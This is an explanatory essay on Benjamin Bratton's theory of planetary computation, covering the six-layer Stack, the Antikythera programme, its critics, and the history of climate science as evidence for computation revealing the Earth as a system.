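# Planetary computation: a philosophical view of AI, society and the Earth

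## What planetary computation means

Planetary computation is the global system of sensors, satellites, cables, data centres and software, considered both as infrastructure and as a means of knowing the planet. The term comes chiefly from Benjamin Bratton, an American philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, who uses it interchangeably with "planetary-scale computation". Since 2022 he has developed the idea at Antikythera, a think tank he directs at the non-profit Berggruen Institute.

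Bratton gives the term two senses in Antikythera's *Everything's Computer!*, the programme's longest statement of its position. The first is the apparatus itself, meaning its hardware and software. The second is all the ways that apparatus lets people learn about the Earth "in a manner otherwise unthinkable". The Event Horizon Telescope illustrates both. Astronomers pointed radio dishes on several continents at the galaxy M87 and used atomic clocks to time the recordings as the Earth's rotation moved the dishes into new positions. Computers then combined the recordings into the first picture of a black hole, which the team published in 2019. The dishes, clocks and processors fit the first sense of planetary computation, and the picture they produced fits the second.

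Bratton writes that planetary computation is for feats like this, though he does not claim that they are its main use. In *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, the interview that launched the programme, he complains that people have turned the system into "a giant slot machine".

Bratton uses "planetary" to describe the Earth as a physical system that existed before humans and does not centre on them, and "global" to describe the world of trade and states. Planetarity is his term for the condition of being inescapably part of that physical system and knowing it. The main philosophical claim is therefore that computation has changed what people are able to think. A reader can doubt this while accepting that the cables and data centres exist.

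The internet is only part of this system. It is a set of networks that exchange data under shared protocols, and the term does not ordinarily cover a chip factory or a supercomputer simulating the ocean. Cloud computing, the business of renting out storage and processing in distant data centres, is narrower still. It corresponds roughly to one of the six layers in the Stack, Bratton's model of the whole system. Bratton also distinguishes the system from older networks that joined continents, such as railways and telephone cables. A telephone cable delivers what the caller puts into it, whereas the newer infrastructure sorts and structures information on the way.

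Planetary computation is most likely to be confused with "planetary computing", a term engineers use for platforms such as Google Earth Engine and Microsoft's Planetary Computer. These platforms keep large archives of satellite images and other environmental data close to the processors, so a researcher can map forest loss across a continent without first downloading the images. They are good examples of planetary computation in the second sense, but many engineers have built them without holding any philosophical view.

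### Instrumental and epistemological technologies

The two senses rest on a distinction between instrumental and epistemological technologies. An instrumental technology affects society mainly through the work it does as a tool, while an epistemological technology does so mainly through what it reveals about the world. In *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation, Bratton (2025) gives the examples of a bulldozer and a telescope. The bulldozer moves dirt, so people can build cities faster. Galileo's telescope showed him moons orbiting Jupiter and a full set of phases of Venus, both of which were evidence against a universe in which everything orbits the Earth.

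Bratton describes the process as a loop. People build an instrument based on how they think the world works. When they use it well, it produces results that don't fit those ideas, and they have to revise them. Bratton borrows Freud's idea of a "Copernican trauma" to describe the shock of learning that one is less central than one had thought.

The history of the telescope doesn't quite fit the claim that instruments give us ideas that were "otherwise unthinkable". Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, using geometry and naked-eye observations, more than sixty years before anyone pointed a telescope at the sky. The telescope later made his idea much harder to reject. Physicists had likewise described black holes mathematically long before anyone had a picture of one, as Bratton himself points out. These cases support a weaker claim, that instruments turn conjectures into things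 people are obliged to believe. That effect is still large, and it is enough to support most of Bratton's argument.

The same device can be both instrumental and epistemological, because the labels describe effects. In 1609, for example, Galileo offered his telescope to the Venetian authorities as a way of spotting ships, which is an instrumental use. Bratton told Nils Gilman in an interview that the two poles are "necessarily combined", and he counts computation as both kinds of technology. It is instrumental in laying fibre-optic cable between continents and filling orbits with satellites, and epistemological in astronomy, genomics and climate science, the last of which is the example he returns to most often.

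The origin of the distinction is less clear than Bratton's lectures suggest. He credits it to *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 book about the long-run possibilities of technology by Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist who wrote *Solaris*. In a lecture at MIT for Antikythera, he presents "instrumental" and "existential" technologies as Lem's own pair, with microscopes and telescopes as examples of the second. In the launch interview, he had more carefully called his distinction "related" to Lem's existential technologies.

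In *Existential Technologies*, an essay Antikythera published on Lem's *Summa*, Bogna Konior offers the concept of existential technologies as her own proposal. She builds it from a remark Lem makes once, in passing, that humans have not yet grown in stature and only their capacity for good and evil has expanded. Existential technologies, for her, change what the species is, while "functional" ones, such as medicines and weapons, are those with which people help or harm one another. Language is her main example of an existential technology, and she thinks it may take millennia to tell which kind a given technology was. She also includes cloning, gene editing and machines that produce knowledge, so her category is much wider than Bratton's, and "epistemological" is the safer word for his purposes.

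### What counts as computation

Engineers and computer scientists use "computation" in a narrow sense, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A machine has a finite table of rules. At each step it reads a symbol from its tape, and the table determines what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other when given its description, which is the principle behind the general-purpose computer. He also proved that there are questions no such machine can settle. In practice engineers also require that somebody has decided what the physical states stand for, such as one voltage for 0 and another for 1, so that the answer can be right or wrong.

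Bratton's sense is much broader. Antikythera's *Planetary Computation* describes computation as a "rules-based, output-generating operation", which includes both what Turing's machines do and how living things handle local information. The programme's slogan is therefore that computation "was discovered as much as it was invented". On this view, genes, molecules and neurons were computing long before engineers existed, and silicon chips are rapidly improving approximations of what they do. Bratton adds that the machines built so far are inefficient compared with matter itself.

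A modest reading of the slogan concerns only mathematics. The boundary between the computable and the uncomputable is a mathematical fact that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church discovered by different routes in 1936, and neither chose where it fell. Bratton means more than this, and his best support is probably something like the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time and adds the amino acid that each triplet specifies. Like Turing's machine, it has an input, an output and a table of rules.

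It is hard to know where to stop counting physical processes as computation. A river also turns rainfall into a course downhill in a lawful way. In 1990 the philosopher John Searle argued that, with a loose enough mapping from physical states to symbols, the wall behind him was running a word processor. If everything computes, we learn nothing about the planet from being told that it computes. Bratton does not draw a line. In the Long Now talk he mentions the physicist Stephen Wolfram's proposal that the whole universe is a computation, and replies, "could be. Sure." A defender could do better by limiting computation to processes that can go wrong. A ribosome that adds the wrong amino acid has made an error, judged by what the cell needs to survive, but no course a river takes is an error. This test would still count biological processes as computation while excluding rivers and walls.

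Only some claims about planetary computation depend on the broad sense of computation. The apparatus exists on any definition. The narrow sense is also enough for the black hole picture, for climate simulation, and for the argument that states now compete over chips and data centres, because all of these involve ordinary computers. Bratton needs the broad sense when he says that computation is something the planet does through humans, or that it has always been planetary in scale because biology does it. So does Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, who argues that life itself is computation in *What Is Life?*, a book in Antikythera's series. The idea of planetary sapience, which presents machine intelligence as the continuation of a natural history, also relies heavily on the broad sense. A reader who rejects natural computation would have to give up these last claims but could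 still accept the earlier ones.

Bratton also counts Sumerian clay tablets as computation. Many of the earliest are receipts, and he likes to remind colleagues in literature departments that writing began as accounting. The classification is fairly plausible, since Turing modelled his machine on a person doing sums on squared paper.

### The Antikythera mechanism

The programme takes its name from a geared bronze device that divers recovered in 1901 from a shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. The Antikythera think tank dates the device to 200 BCE, while other estimates put it more than a century later. When the user turned a handle, pointers moved over dials to show the positions of the Sun and Moon in the zodiac, the date in several calendars and upcoming eclipses.

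The Antikythera mechanism calculates the Moon's motion using gears with specific numbers of teeth. Ancient astronomers knew that the Moon goes round the zodiac 254 times in almost exactly 19 years. In the mechanism, a wheel of 64 teeth drives one of 38, a wheel of 48 drives one of 24, and a wheel of 127 drives one of 32. Multiplying the ratios, 64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32, gives 254/19, so the Moon makes about 13.37 turns for each yearly turn of the Sun's wheel. This is computation in the narrow sense, because the makers gave every pointer a meaning. The mechanism is not a general-purpose computer, because setting it to a different problem would require cutting new gears. Bratton concedes in the MIT lecture that its title as the first computer is probably apocryphal.

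Bratton is drawn to the computer's purpose. People used it to work out the state of the heavens and, from that, their own place in relation to them. He concludes that computing was "born of cosmology", both in the astronomer's sense and in the anthropologist's, where a cosmology is a people's account of its place in the world. He contrasts this with what he sees as a habit in continental philosophy, especially in Martin Heidegger and Jacques Derrida, of treating calculation as a lower form of thought. A computer from roughly the time and place in which Western philosophy began lets him offer a different account of calculation's origins.

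The programme's claim that the mechanism also guided its users over the surface of the globe is doubtful, because the dials show the sky for a given date and don't give a position at sea. Historians mostly treat the device as an astronomical calendar, perhaps one for teaching or display. The argument for the name still holds, since orientation in Bratton's sense doesn't depend on steering a ship.

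### From *The Stack* to Antikythera

Bratton was using the terms "planetary-scale computation" and "accidental megastructure" in print by March 2014, in *The Black Stack* (Bratton, 2014). The second is his name for a vast structure that people built piece by piece, for many purposes, without an overall plan. MIT Press published the book that the essay anticipated, *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty*, in early 2016. In *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation’s Next Phase*, he recalls writing most of the book between 2011 and 2014, when American foreign policy still assumed that internet access would bring down autocracies. Humanities scholars at the time preferred to study particular local settings, but he wanted a picture of the whole. He calls the book a framework for recognising patterns more than a map, and he expected new technologies to replace whatever occupied each of its layers.

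From 2016 Bratton directed research at the Strelka Institute, a school of architecture and design in Moscow, where he ran two programmes, The New Normal and The Terraforming. The Terraforming started from the premise that industry had already remade the Earth by accident and that people would have to make the next changes deliberately. Strelka suspended its programmes after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Antikythera began work the same year, and Bratton traces its origins to his work in Moscow.

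The new think tank opened with five research areas, including "synthetic catallaxy", its term for computational economics, pricing and planning. By March 2026, the list in Gray Area's *The Stack Decade (Told You So)*, an announcement of an anniversary lecture, no longer included economics and had added an area called "Agentworld". In 2025 the think tank launched a peer-reviewed journal and a book series with MIT Press. The journal has published the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles and the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker. Its editor-in-chief is Bratton, who defined "planetary computation" and now runs a principal venue for discussing it, so it is sensible to read the programme's definitions with that in mind.

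MIT Press issued *The Stack, 10th anniversary edition with new preface by the author* in February 2026. Bratton identifies two changes since the first edition. First, the single system he described has multiplied into rival "hemispherical stacks", each organised around a state or bloc such as the United States, China, India or the European Union. Second, equipment and institutions designed for artificial intelligence are beginning to replace the contents of every layer.

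An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted during training to fit large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, starts by learning to predict the next piece of a text. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that pursues a task through many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. For example, it might search for information, write a program, run it and correct the errors. Bratton classes agents as Users, his term for anything that can send purposeful signals through the Stack. He remarks that a passenger in a driverless car is sitting inside another User.

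Alignment means making an AI system behave in accordance with chosen intentions, values or norms. It is difficult partly because a model can learn to score well in training without doing what its makers wanted. Bratton does not object to alignment in the everyday sense that an AI should do what people ask and refuse to make chemical weapons. He objects to using human values as the long-run standard, and in *After Alignment*, a 2023 lecture for Antikythera, he calls ethics and alignment together "necessary but insufficient" for steering machine intelligence.

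## The Stack: six layers of computing, from mines to users

In network engineering, a stack is a set of layers that divide up the work of communication. Each layer does one job for the layer above it and relies on the layer below. *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (Braden, 1989) describes the internet's four-layer stack. When someone sends an email, their email program, at the application layer, passes the message to the transport layer, which cuts it into numbered pieces and resends any that go missing. The internet layer labels each piece with the numerical addresses of the sending and receiving computers, and the link layer transmits it as electrical, light or radio signals to the next device on the route. The recipient's computer then reverses these steps.

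This division lets engineers replace one layer and leave the others alone. Carpenter (1996), in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, wrote that the Internet Protocol, which handles addressing, must not depend on the hardware that carries it. Because engineers kept to that rule, people could move from telephone lines to fibre and Wi-Fi without giving up their email programs. The internet layer is much harder to replace, because everything else depends on it and nearly everyone has to change it together. Carpenter was already listing the limits of IPv4, the protocol's fourth version, as a reason for change, and thirty years later the move to IPv6 is still unfinished.

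Bratton applies this arrangement to the whole planet. He keeps the replaceable layers and the idea that a user's command travels down through them and the result comes back up. McKenzie Wark, reviewing *The Stack* for Public Seminar (2016), adds that each layer can have its own form of government. A city council, a cloud company and a standards body may each control part of the same system on different principles.

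### The six layers

The Earth layer, at the bottom, holds the minerals, metals and energy that people use to make and run computers. Bratton also treats the planet here as something that scientists study with computers. When the book came out, access to minerals was a subject for policy specialists. Bratton says it is now front-page news, as the United States and China compete for supplies and technology companies rush to secure electricity for AI. He thinks this demand for electricity may finally create an economic reason to build the next generation of nuclear power stations.

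The Cloud layer consists of data centres and the platforms that companies and governments run on them. It provides storage and processing, along with services that people used to get mainly from states, such as maps and proof of identity. In 2014 Bratton argued that a platform is a third kind of institution, alongside states and markets. Its owner sets the rules for everyone, as a state does, but participants deal with one another within those rules, as they do in a market. The main change since then is that app bans, withdrawals of service and closer ties with governments have confined many global platforms to their home blocs.

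Bratton's City layer consists of the built places where people live with all this equipment. He is interested in how computation sorts people and goods between these places. Much of the food, energy and merchandise used in residential areas comes from zones with hardly anyone in them, and he doubts that anyone could coordinate the two without software. Over the decade, phones became even more necessary for getting around a city and QR codes spread everywhere, but he is reluctant to say that cities got smarter.

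The Address layer is the set of names and numbers that let a computer pick out one thing, such as a phone, a shipping container, a database entry or a single payment, from all the others. Bratton stresses how many addresses are available, and in 2014 he put the supply of IPv6 addresses at roughly 10²³ per person. That figure is too low, since IPv6 allows 2¹²⁸ addresses, or about 4 × 10²⁸ for each of eight billion people. His figure is closer to the number for each square metre of the Earth's surface. He also writes of "deep address", the addressing of relations between things, such as the fact that a certain passenger holds a certain seat. Since 2016 the most visible additions to this layer have been blockchains, which are shared public registers of who owns which digital token. Bratton expects the next decade's effort to go into producing new data about the world for training AI.

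An Interface is anything, such as an icon on a screen, that a User acts on to make the other layers do something. By deciding which actions are available, its designer shapes what people try to do. In the last ten years nearly everyone has acquired a phone, and companies have begun selling headsets that add simulated objects to what the wearer sees. Developers now also train AI agents in simulated "toy worlds" before deploying them in the real one.

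The User layer is at the top, and Bratton thinks it has changed the most. A User is anything that can send purposeful signals, including a person, an algorithm, a robot or "a tree with a sensor on it". The tree is a strange example, because the purpose seems to belong to whoever attached the sensor. A User can also be more than one person. Bratton's example in 2014 was uProxy, a browser add-on that let someone in a censored country connect through a friend's browser abroad, so that the two appeared to a website as one visitor. He now expects AI agents with human-level minds to far outnumber people in this layer.

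Users are at the top of the Stack, but they are not in charge of it. In a passage that Public Seminar quotes, Bratton calls the User layer merely the place where the effects of the other layers are "coherently personified".

### Booking a journey

Suppose a person asks an AI agent to book a flight. *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (FinWave Japan, 2026) reported in November that an agent made by Booked AI had already done this with a real ticket, from finding the flight to booking it, paying and obtaining the ticket. Booked AI worked with Travelport, which connects airlines to travel agencies, with Mastercard, and with Basis Theory, which stores card details. The four firms presented the purchase as a demonstration and did not name the airline or the price. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) also described a new consumer service that can book trips, concert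 tickets and restaurants.

The traveller in this example is the User, and the chat window is the Interface. The traveller might ask to be in New York by Friday lunchtime, but an airline cannot sell a seat from a request that vague. Travelport's chief technology officer, Andrew Jordan, told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, that the agent can't leave the traveller in Philadelphia and treat that as close enough.

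The request therefore has to become a set of addresses. New York becomes an airport code, Friday becomes a date, and the flight, fare, passenger and payment card each need their own identifier. The City layer supplies both the mast that picks up the phone's signal and the two airports, whose runways and gates limit which flights exist.

In the Cloud layer, the AI model runs on processors in a data centre, while Travelport and the airline keep the fares and reservations on their own systems. Basis Theory holds the card number in a separate vault. In the Earth layer, power stations supply the electricity that all these machines use as they work. The machines also contain copper, silicon and other materials that miners dug up years before the traveller planned the trip.

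On the way back up, the power lets the processors run the search, and the airline's system returns live offers. The agent shows the traveller a flight and a fare, and the traveller approves them. Mastercard then supplies a token that stands in for the card number, so the payment can go through without revealing the number to the agent. Once the payment clears, the airline issues the ticket. An executive at Cognizant, a technology company that works with Travelport, told Mills that the AI can recommend a booking but "the system of record has to commit". The traveller probably gets a QR code to scan at the airport, back in the City layer.

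The comparison with a network stack fails here. When someone sends an email, each layer exchanges data only with the layers next to it, and engineers have specified exactly what passes between them. During the booking, the agent's messages go back and forth between masts and servers many times, and every step uses addresses. No standards body has specified what the City layer must pass to the Address layer. Bratton's six layers are therefore better understood as aspects of one event than as stages of a process.

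### The agent as the User

From Travelport's side of the same booking, the agent is the User under Bratton's definition, because it sends the search, reads the offers and starts the payment. Its Interface is an API, a set of commands that one program makes available to another. The airports, data centres and power stations in the lower layers work as they did before.

The agent is therefore both the traveller's Interface and Travelport's User. If it asks a second agent to find a hotel, the second agent becomes an Interface for the first. Bratton concludes that agents have blurred the boundary between the two layers, "perhaps forever". Engineers used to keep the two roles separate. Braden described a computer on the internet as running programs "on behalf of user(s)", who were outside the network. In Bratton's model, a program can itself be a User.

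The companies in the demonstration were less willing to do so. They had the traveller approve the exact booking and price before any money moved. Mastercard's software then checked the payment against this approval and would have stopped it if the two had not matched. According to FinWave Japan, any further purchase would have needed new approval from the cardholder. The agent could act as a User while searching, but it had no authority to spend on its own judgement.

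United Airlines has gone further and banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, as Stoltz (2026) reported in November in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*. An agent may be able to fill in United's forms and still not be allowed to use them. Bratton's definition of a User covers only the ability, but in practice an agent also needs the system owner's permission. Bratton came close to this problem in 2014, when he asked whether anything with an internet address is a User, but he left the question open.

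The definition also can't settle who is responsible. If the agent books the wrong Friday, the traveller will want a refund from a company, and a regulator that finds the refund was mishandled will fine a company too. A contract can still clearly separate Interface from User even if the software blurs the two.

### An accidental megastructure

Bratton calls the Stack an accidental megastructure because nobody planned the whole, although people built its parts deliberately. The economist Friedrich Hayek, borrowing from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson, described such things as the results of human action but not of human design. Languages are the usual example.

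The internet is good evidence for Bratton's claim. Carpenter wrote that it had grown from modest beginnings "rather than from a Grand Plan". Many of its engineers thought that it had no architecture, only a tradition that nobody had written down for the first 25 years. Carpenter compared its growth to that of a city that people renew one street at a time, and was glad that nobody owned it and nobody could turn it off. But governments can now turn off the internet within their own borders, as Egypt did in 2011.

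The connections between industries are even harder to attribute to a planner. Airlines began to computerise their reservations around 1960, and chip designers developed the predecessors of today's AI processors largely to draw video game graphics. A language model that buys a plane ticket relies on both technologies, but nobody in either industry was preparing for that use.

Almost every part of the Stack, taken by itself, had a planner. The US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The designers of the internet's protocols chose modularity, and Carpenter recommended a single naming structure for everyone. China's government built its system of internet filters. Companies choose the sites of their data centres and sign contracts for the power.

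AI has brought much more planning across layers. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Jensen Huang (2026) estimated that companies had spent a few hundred billion dollars on AI infrastructure and still needed to build trillions more. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips, so he has an interest in a large figure. Still, a company that orders processors, a building and a power supply for one AI system is planning several layers together. The word "accidental" describes the Stack of 2016 better than the one now being built. Antikythera says more accurately that the system "both evolved and was planned in irregular steps".

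The word still distinguishes the Stack, which spread across the planet without an overall designer, from the few computing systems that people tried to plan for a whole society. Bratton discusses two of these in the book. Soviet researchers proposed a national network for running the planned economy, and in the early 1970s the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed Cybersyn to help Chile's government coordinate its nationalised factories. The Soviet state never built the full network, and Cybersyn did not survive the coup of 1973.

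### Whether so large a picture explains anything

Some of Bratton's most sympathetic readers have doubted that the Stack explains much. In *Architectures of Managerial Triumphalism*, a review for the journal *boundary 2*, the sociologist Scannell accepts Bratton's premise that cloud platforms, phone apps, smart grids and automation belong together, but often can't tell whether a layer is a real thing or a convenient way of talking. Scannell also objects that Bratton slides from describing machines that exercise power to describing a machine that *is* the state, and that he stops just when he might show where the system is heading and who will be hurt.

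Scannell quotes the game designer and critic Ian Bogost on how overwhelming the book is to read. In his own review, *Ian Bogost reviews The Stack* (2017), Bogost challenges the book more sharply, asking whether agriculture or the internal combustion engine would also count as a Stack, and whether the layers are natural, analytical or merely rhetorical.

Agriculture fits the scheme rather well. Soil and water could be its Earth layer, granaries and railways its Cloud, and market towns its City. Land registries and cattle tags could be its Address layer, shop counters its Interface, and the people who eat the food its Users. If any big technology can fill the six layers, we learn nothing special about computing from the fact that it fills them too.

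The list of layers doesn't show what makes computing different, so a defender of Bratton would have to point to something else. Speed and generality are both real differences. Buying a loaf doesn't send a command to a wheat field and bring back an answer within seconds, but Antikythera claims roughly this about every tap on a phone. The same processors can also book a flight, run a bank or model the climate, while a combine harvester has far fewer uses.

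Bratton's closest thing to a reply is his remark that the Stack is a heuristic more than a map, though he names neither reviewer. He already held this position in 2014, when he wrote that the Stack "both does and does not exist as such".

Because the Stack is a heuristic, the fair test is whether it led people to notice things that mattered. The User layer did this well. In 2014, Bratton was already counting sensors, financial algorithms and robots as users, when most writers about technology still pictured a person at a screen. The Stack was less useful on chips, which have no layer of their own even though they have become one of the main objects of rivalry between states.

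The reply also conflicts with Bratton's claims that the Stack takes over the functions of a state and redraws political geography, because a framework for noticing patterns can do neither. Those claims are about particular companies, machines and governments, so they need separate evidence, though the layers can help researchers decide where to look for it.

### Who owns the layers

Berry (2025), a digital humanities scholar at the University of Sussex, worries instead about what *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* calls "computational ideology", the habit of treating computation as an independent force that shapes society when it is infrastructure that people have made. He links it to what Marx called commodity fetishism, in which relations between people look like relations between things. A shopper, for instance, sees a coat and its price but not the bargain between the factory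 owner and the workers who sewed it. Berry thinks that talk of AI systems that "learn", "create" and "evolve" makes the problem worse, because it suggests natural growth and hides the labour and equipment behind these systems.

Berry does not direct this charge at Bratton, but it fits some of the writing from Bratton's programme, Antikythera. It describes computation as infrastructure that "remakes philosophy, science, and society in its image", in a sentence that mentions no companies, workers or governments. In Bratton's vocabulary, the flight booking was a User sending a request down to the Cloud and getting a reply. That description leaves out an agreement among several firms that the airline would remain the seller and that no other company's checkout would come between it and the customer. Jordan presented this arrangement as a selling point, since airlines could accept AI agents and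 keep control of sales and payment.

Scannell makes a related point in his review, which describes the accidental megastructure as the offspring of "digitally driven capitalism". Even without an overall plan or any agreement, thousands of firms that seek profit in similar ways can push the whole system in one direction.

Bratton does not appear to have answered Berry. The closest he comes is an older passage from *The Stack*, quoted at length in Public Seminar, where he denies that planetary computation is a "secondary" expression of capitalist economics. He suggests that the reverse may be just as valid, because the economy of the late twentieth century is hard to imagine without computers. This is reasonable as history, since global finance and long supply chains did depend on them. But it doesn't answer Berry's objection, because somebody owned the computers whether capitalism produced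 them or they made that kind of capitalism possible.

Other parts of Bratton's work offer a better reply. He argues that a platform lasts only if the information it gathers from users is worth more than the cost of serving them, and he calls the difference a platform surplus. In 2014 he described the bargain between platforms and their users as "more extractive than constitutional". Someone owns the surplus, so his theory could accommodate Berry's correction. That would mean asking who owns each layer, who does the work and who can shut other people out.

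### Other lists of layers

Other writers have divided computing differently. Huang proposes five layers for AI, from the bottom up: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Haroon Sheikh, in a 2022 article on European digital sovereignty, used seven layers based partly on Bratton's. The lists line up roughly as follows.

| Bratton | Huang | Sheikh |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Energy | Resources |
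| (no separate layer) | Chips | Chips |
| Cloud | Infrastructure, models | Network, cloud, intelligence |
| City | (none) | (none) |
| Address | (none) | (none) |
| Interface | Applications | Applications, connected devices |
| User | (none) | (none) |

Huang and Sheikh both give chips a layer and leave out users. That makes sense for their purposes, since Huang is describing what companies have to build and buy, and Sheikh wanted to know which capacities the European Union has and lacks. A minister would learn more from either list than from Bratton's about whether a country could run its own AI, but little about the people who live beside a data centre, or about someone who can't board a plane because a database has the wrong name.

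Self-driving cars show the difference most clearly. Huang counts one as an application, a product at the top of a supply chain, while Bratton counts it as a User, one more participant in the city's traffic. Someone working from Huang's list would ask what the car needs to run, but Bratton's list leads more naturally to asking what the car is allowed to do and who is responsible for it.

Even the engineers' layers are partly a matter of choice. The internet's designers used four layers to describe much the same activity that a rival international model, OSI, divides into seven. Braden noted that the internet's application layer performs the functions of OSI's top two. The media theorist Geert Lovink has complained that "the stack" is in danger of becoming a container for anything at all, and the growing number of lists of layers partly supports his complaint. The engineers could at least test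 their layers, because a badly drawn boundary between them would produce software that didn't work.

Gabriele de Seta's account of the Chinese internet departs further from Bratton's. In 2021 de Seta proposed adding gateways, sieves and domes to the original six layers. Gateways connect one system to another, as QR codes do. Sieves are the filters, blacklists and identity checks that let some users through and stop others. Domes close off part of the network from the rest. All three concern who and what can pass, which is easy to overlook in a diagram where signals run smoothly from top to bottom. The concepts are useful well outside China. For example, United's ban on booking agents works as a sieve but has no obvious place among Bratton's six layers.

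## The claim that computers revealed the Earth as a system

Bratton also claims that people came to understand the Earth as a single changing system because they had covered it with sensors and built computers to interpret the readings. A reader could accept this claim about knowledge while rejecting all six of his layers, which describe the equipment of planetary computation and its users. His main evidence for the claim is climate science, and his second example is the picture of a black hole.

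### The planet and the globe

The idea of the planetary began as a criticism of globalisation, made by Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, a literary theorist at Columbia University. In 1997 a Zurich foundation that had worked with Holocaust survivors was shifting its focus to asylum-seekers around the world, and it asked her for a lecture to mark the change. In *Imperatives to Re-imagine the Future*, Spivak (2025) dates her first thought of planetarity to that year. In *Death of a Discipline* (2003) she proposed replacing the globe with the planet. For her, the globe is the ball covered in lines of latitude and longitude that people trade across and imagine they can control. "The globe is on our computers," she wrote. "No one lives there." She saw the planet as belonging to another system, with people living on it only on loan.

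Spivak therefore connects computers with the globe, whereas Bratton connects them with the planetary. In her 2025 lecture, she describes working with village schools in Bengal, where most of the teachers have never left the area around their homes. Friends and relatives on the other side of the world helped her show the teachers, over Google video, that it is day in one place while it is night in another. She says that this "still does not bring us into planetarity". It is hard to see what picture or measurement could, since by "planet" she means what always exceeds our grasp.

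The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty took the idea from Spivak and gave it scientific content. Chakrabarty (2019), in *The Planet*, distinguishes two meanings of "globe". In "globalisation", the globe is the world that navigators, empires and merchants put together, and humans are at the centre of its story. In "global warming", it is one planet among several. Other planets have warmed too, and the climate scientist James Hansen was still studying Venus in 1978. Chakrabarty calls this second globe the "planet". Humans depend on it for their existence, but it is "profoundly indifferent" to them.

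Chakrabarty's planet is the subject of Earth system science, which studies how the land, oceans, air, ice and living things affect one another. Scientists in the field ask questions that would not occur to anyone looking at the ground, or even at a photograph from space, such as why oxygen has stayed between about 17 and 30 per cent of the atmosphere for some 370 million years. To answer that, they need physics, chemistry, geology and biology, and they compare the Earth with Mars and Venus.

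Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman brought the distinction into political theory with their 2024 book on sovereignty, *Children of a Modest Star*. In their October 2026 essay, *The Politics of the Planetary*, they use "the Planetary" much as Bratton does, and "planetarity" to mean "our inescapable embeddedness" in the Earth system. They think the idea weakens older political concepts, such as citizenship, because those assume a bounded territory and only human members.

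Four years earlier, the introduction to Gilman's launch interview with Bratton had defined planetarity as a technologically mediated *awareness* of that embeddedness. The difference affects Bratton's argument. A medieval farmer was part of the carbon cycle without knowing it, so computers could have created the awareness but not the embeddedness.

### The argument from climate science

Bratton sets out the argument most directly in his MIT lecture for Antikythera. It has two premises and a conclusion:

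1. People know climate change as an empirical fact only because sensors around the world collect data and supercomputers simulate the climate's past, present and future.
2. The concept of the Anthropocene, a period in which humans have become a geological force, depends on that fact, and so does the concept of the planetary.
3. These concepts are therefore achievements of planetary computation.

In a lecture transcribed in *The Telos of Planetary Scale Computation*, Bratton says that he means the concept of climate change, not "the chemical and ecological phenomena". But at MIT he also said that the moral and political consequences of the Anthropocene are "ultimately an effect of planetary computation", and he described climate politics as a mobilisation against the future that a supercomputer simulates.

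### Climate science on paper

In 1896, half a century before electronic computers, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published an estimate of how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature. Carbon dioxide and water vapour let most sunlight through but absorb much of the infrared heat that the ground gives off. Arrhenius used Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the Moon to work out how much they absorb. He then calculated the change in temperature for each band of latitude and each season, allowing for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which took him about a year. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 5 to 6°C, though he expected people to need thousands of years to burn enough fuel to double it.

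Few scientists were convinced. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported laboratory measurements suggesting that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so that adding more would make little difference.

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, reopened the question in 1938. He gathered temperature records from about 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed by about 0.005°C a year over the previous half century, or a quarter of a degree. He calculated that carbon dioxide from fuel accounted for 0.003°C a year, and that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about 2°C. The meteorologists who discussed his paper were polite and mostly doubtful. In 2013 Ed Hawkins and Phil Jones compared his temperature curve with a modern one and found that they agreed closely.

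Callendar had to estimate the rise in carbon dioxide from old and inconsistent measurements. Charles David Keeling replaced them with a continuous record, begun on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in March 1958. His instrument shone infrared light through a sample of air, and a pen drew the result on a strip of paper. The first reading was 313 parts per million. The level fell each summer as northern plants grew and rose again as they decayed, but each year's average was higher than the last, rising from about 316 in 1959 to more than 424 in 2024.

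Keeling's record counts against Bratton's first premise. A single gas analyser on a Pacific island detected the effects of forests growing in Siberia and coal burning in Ohio, which is fairly direct evidence that the Earth behaves as a system. Hans Suess had already shown in 1955 that some of the extra carbon came from fossil fuels. These fuels are so old that they have lost their radioactive carbon, and Suess found less of it in recent wood than in older wood. In 1965, scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned him that carbon dioxide from fuel might noticeably change the climate by the end of the century.

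### What the computer added

In 1965 the size of the effect was still uncertain. Estimates for a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged widely, and the northern hemisphere had been cooling slightly since the 1940s. Computers were already helping to answer Ångström's objection. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass had used one to calculate absorption layer by layer through the atmosphere. In the thin, dry air high above the ground, extra carbon dioxide still affects how much heat escapes to space.

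Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published the most influential of the early computer models in 1967. It represented the atmosphere as a single layered column of air, with no continents, seasons or ocean currents. The computer calculated how radiation and rising air moved heat between the layers, repeating this until the temperatures settled. When Manabe and Wetherald doubled the carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million and kept the amount of water vapour fixed, the surface warmed by 1.33°C. When they let warmer air hold more vapour, as it does in reality, the surface warmed by 2.36°C.

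The model also predicted that the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, would cool as the surface warmed. This gave scientists a way to tell causes of warming apart, because a brighter Sun would tend to warm both. Weather balloons and satellites later detected the cooling, although damage to the ozone layer also contributed to it.

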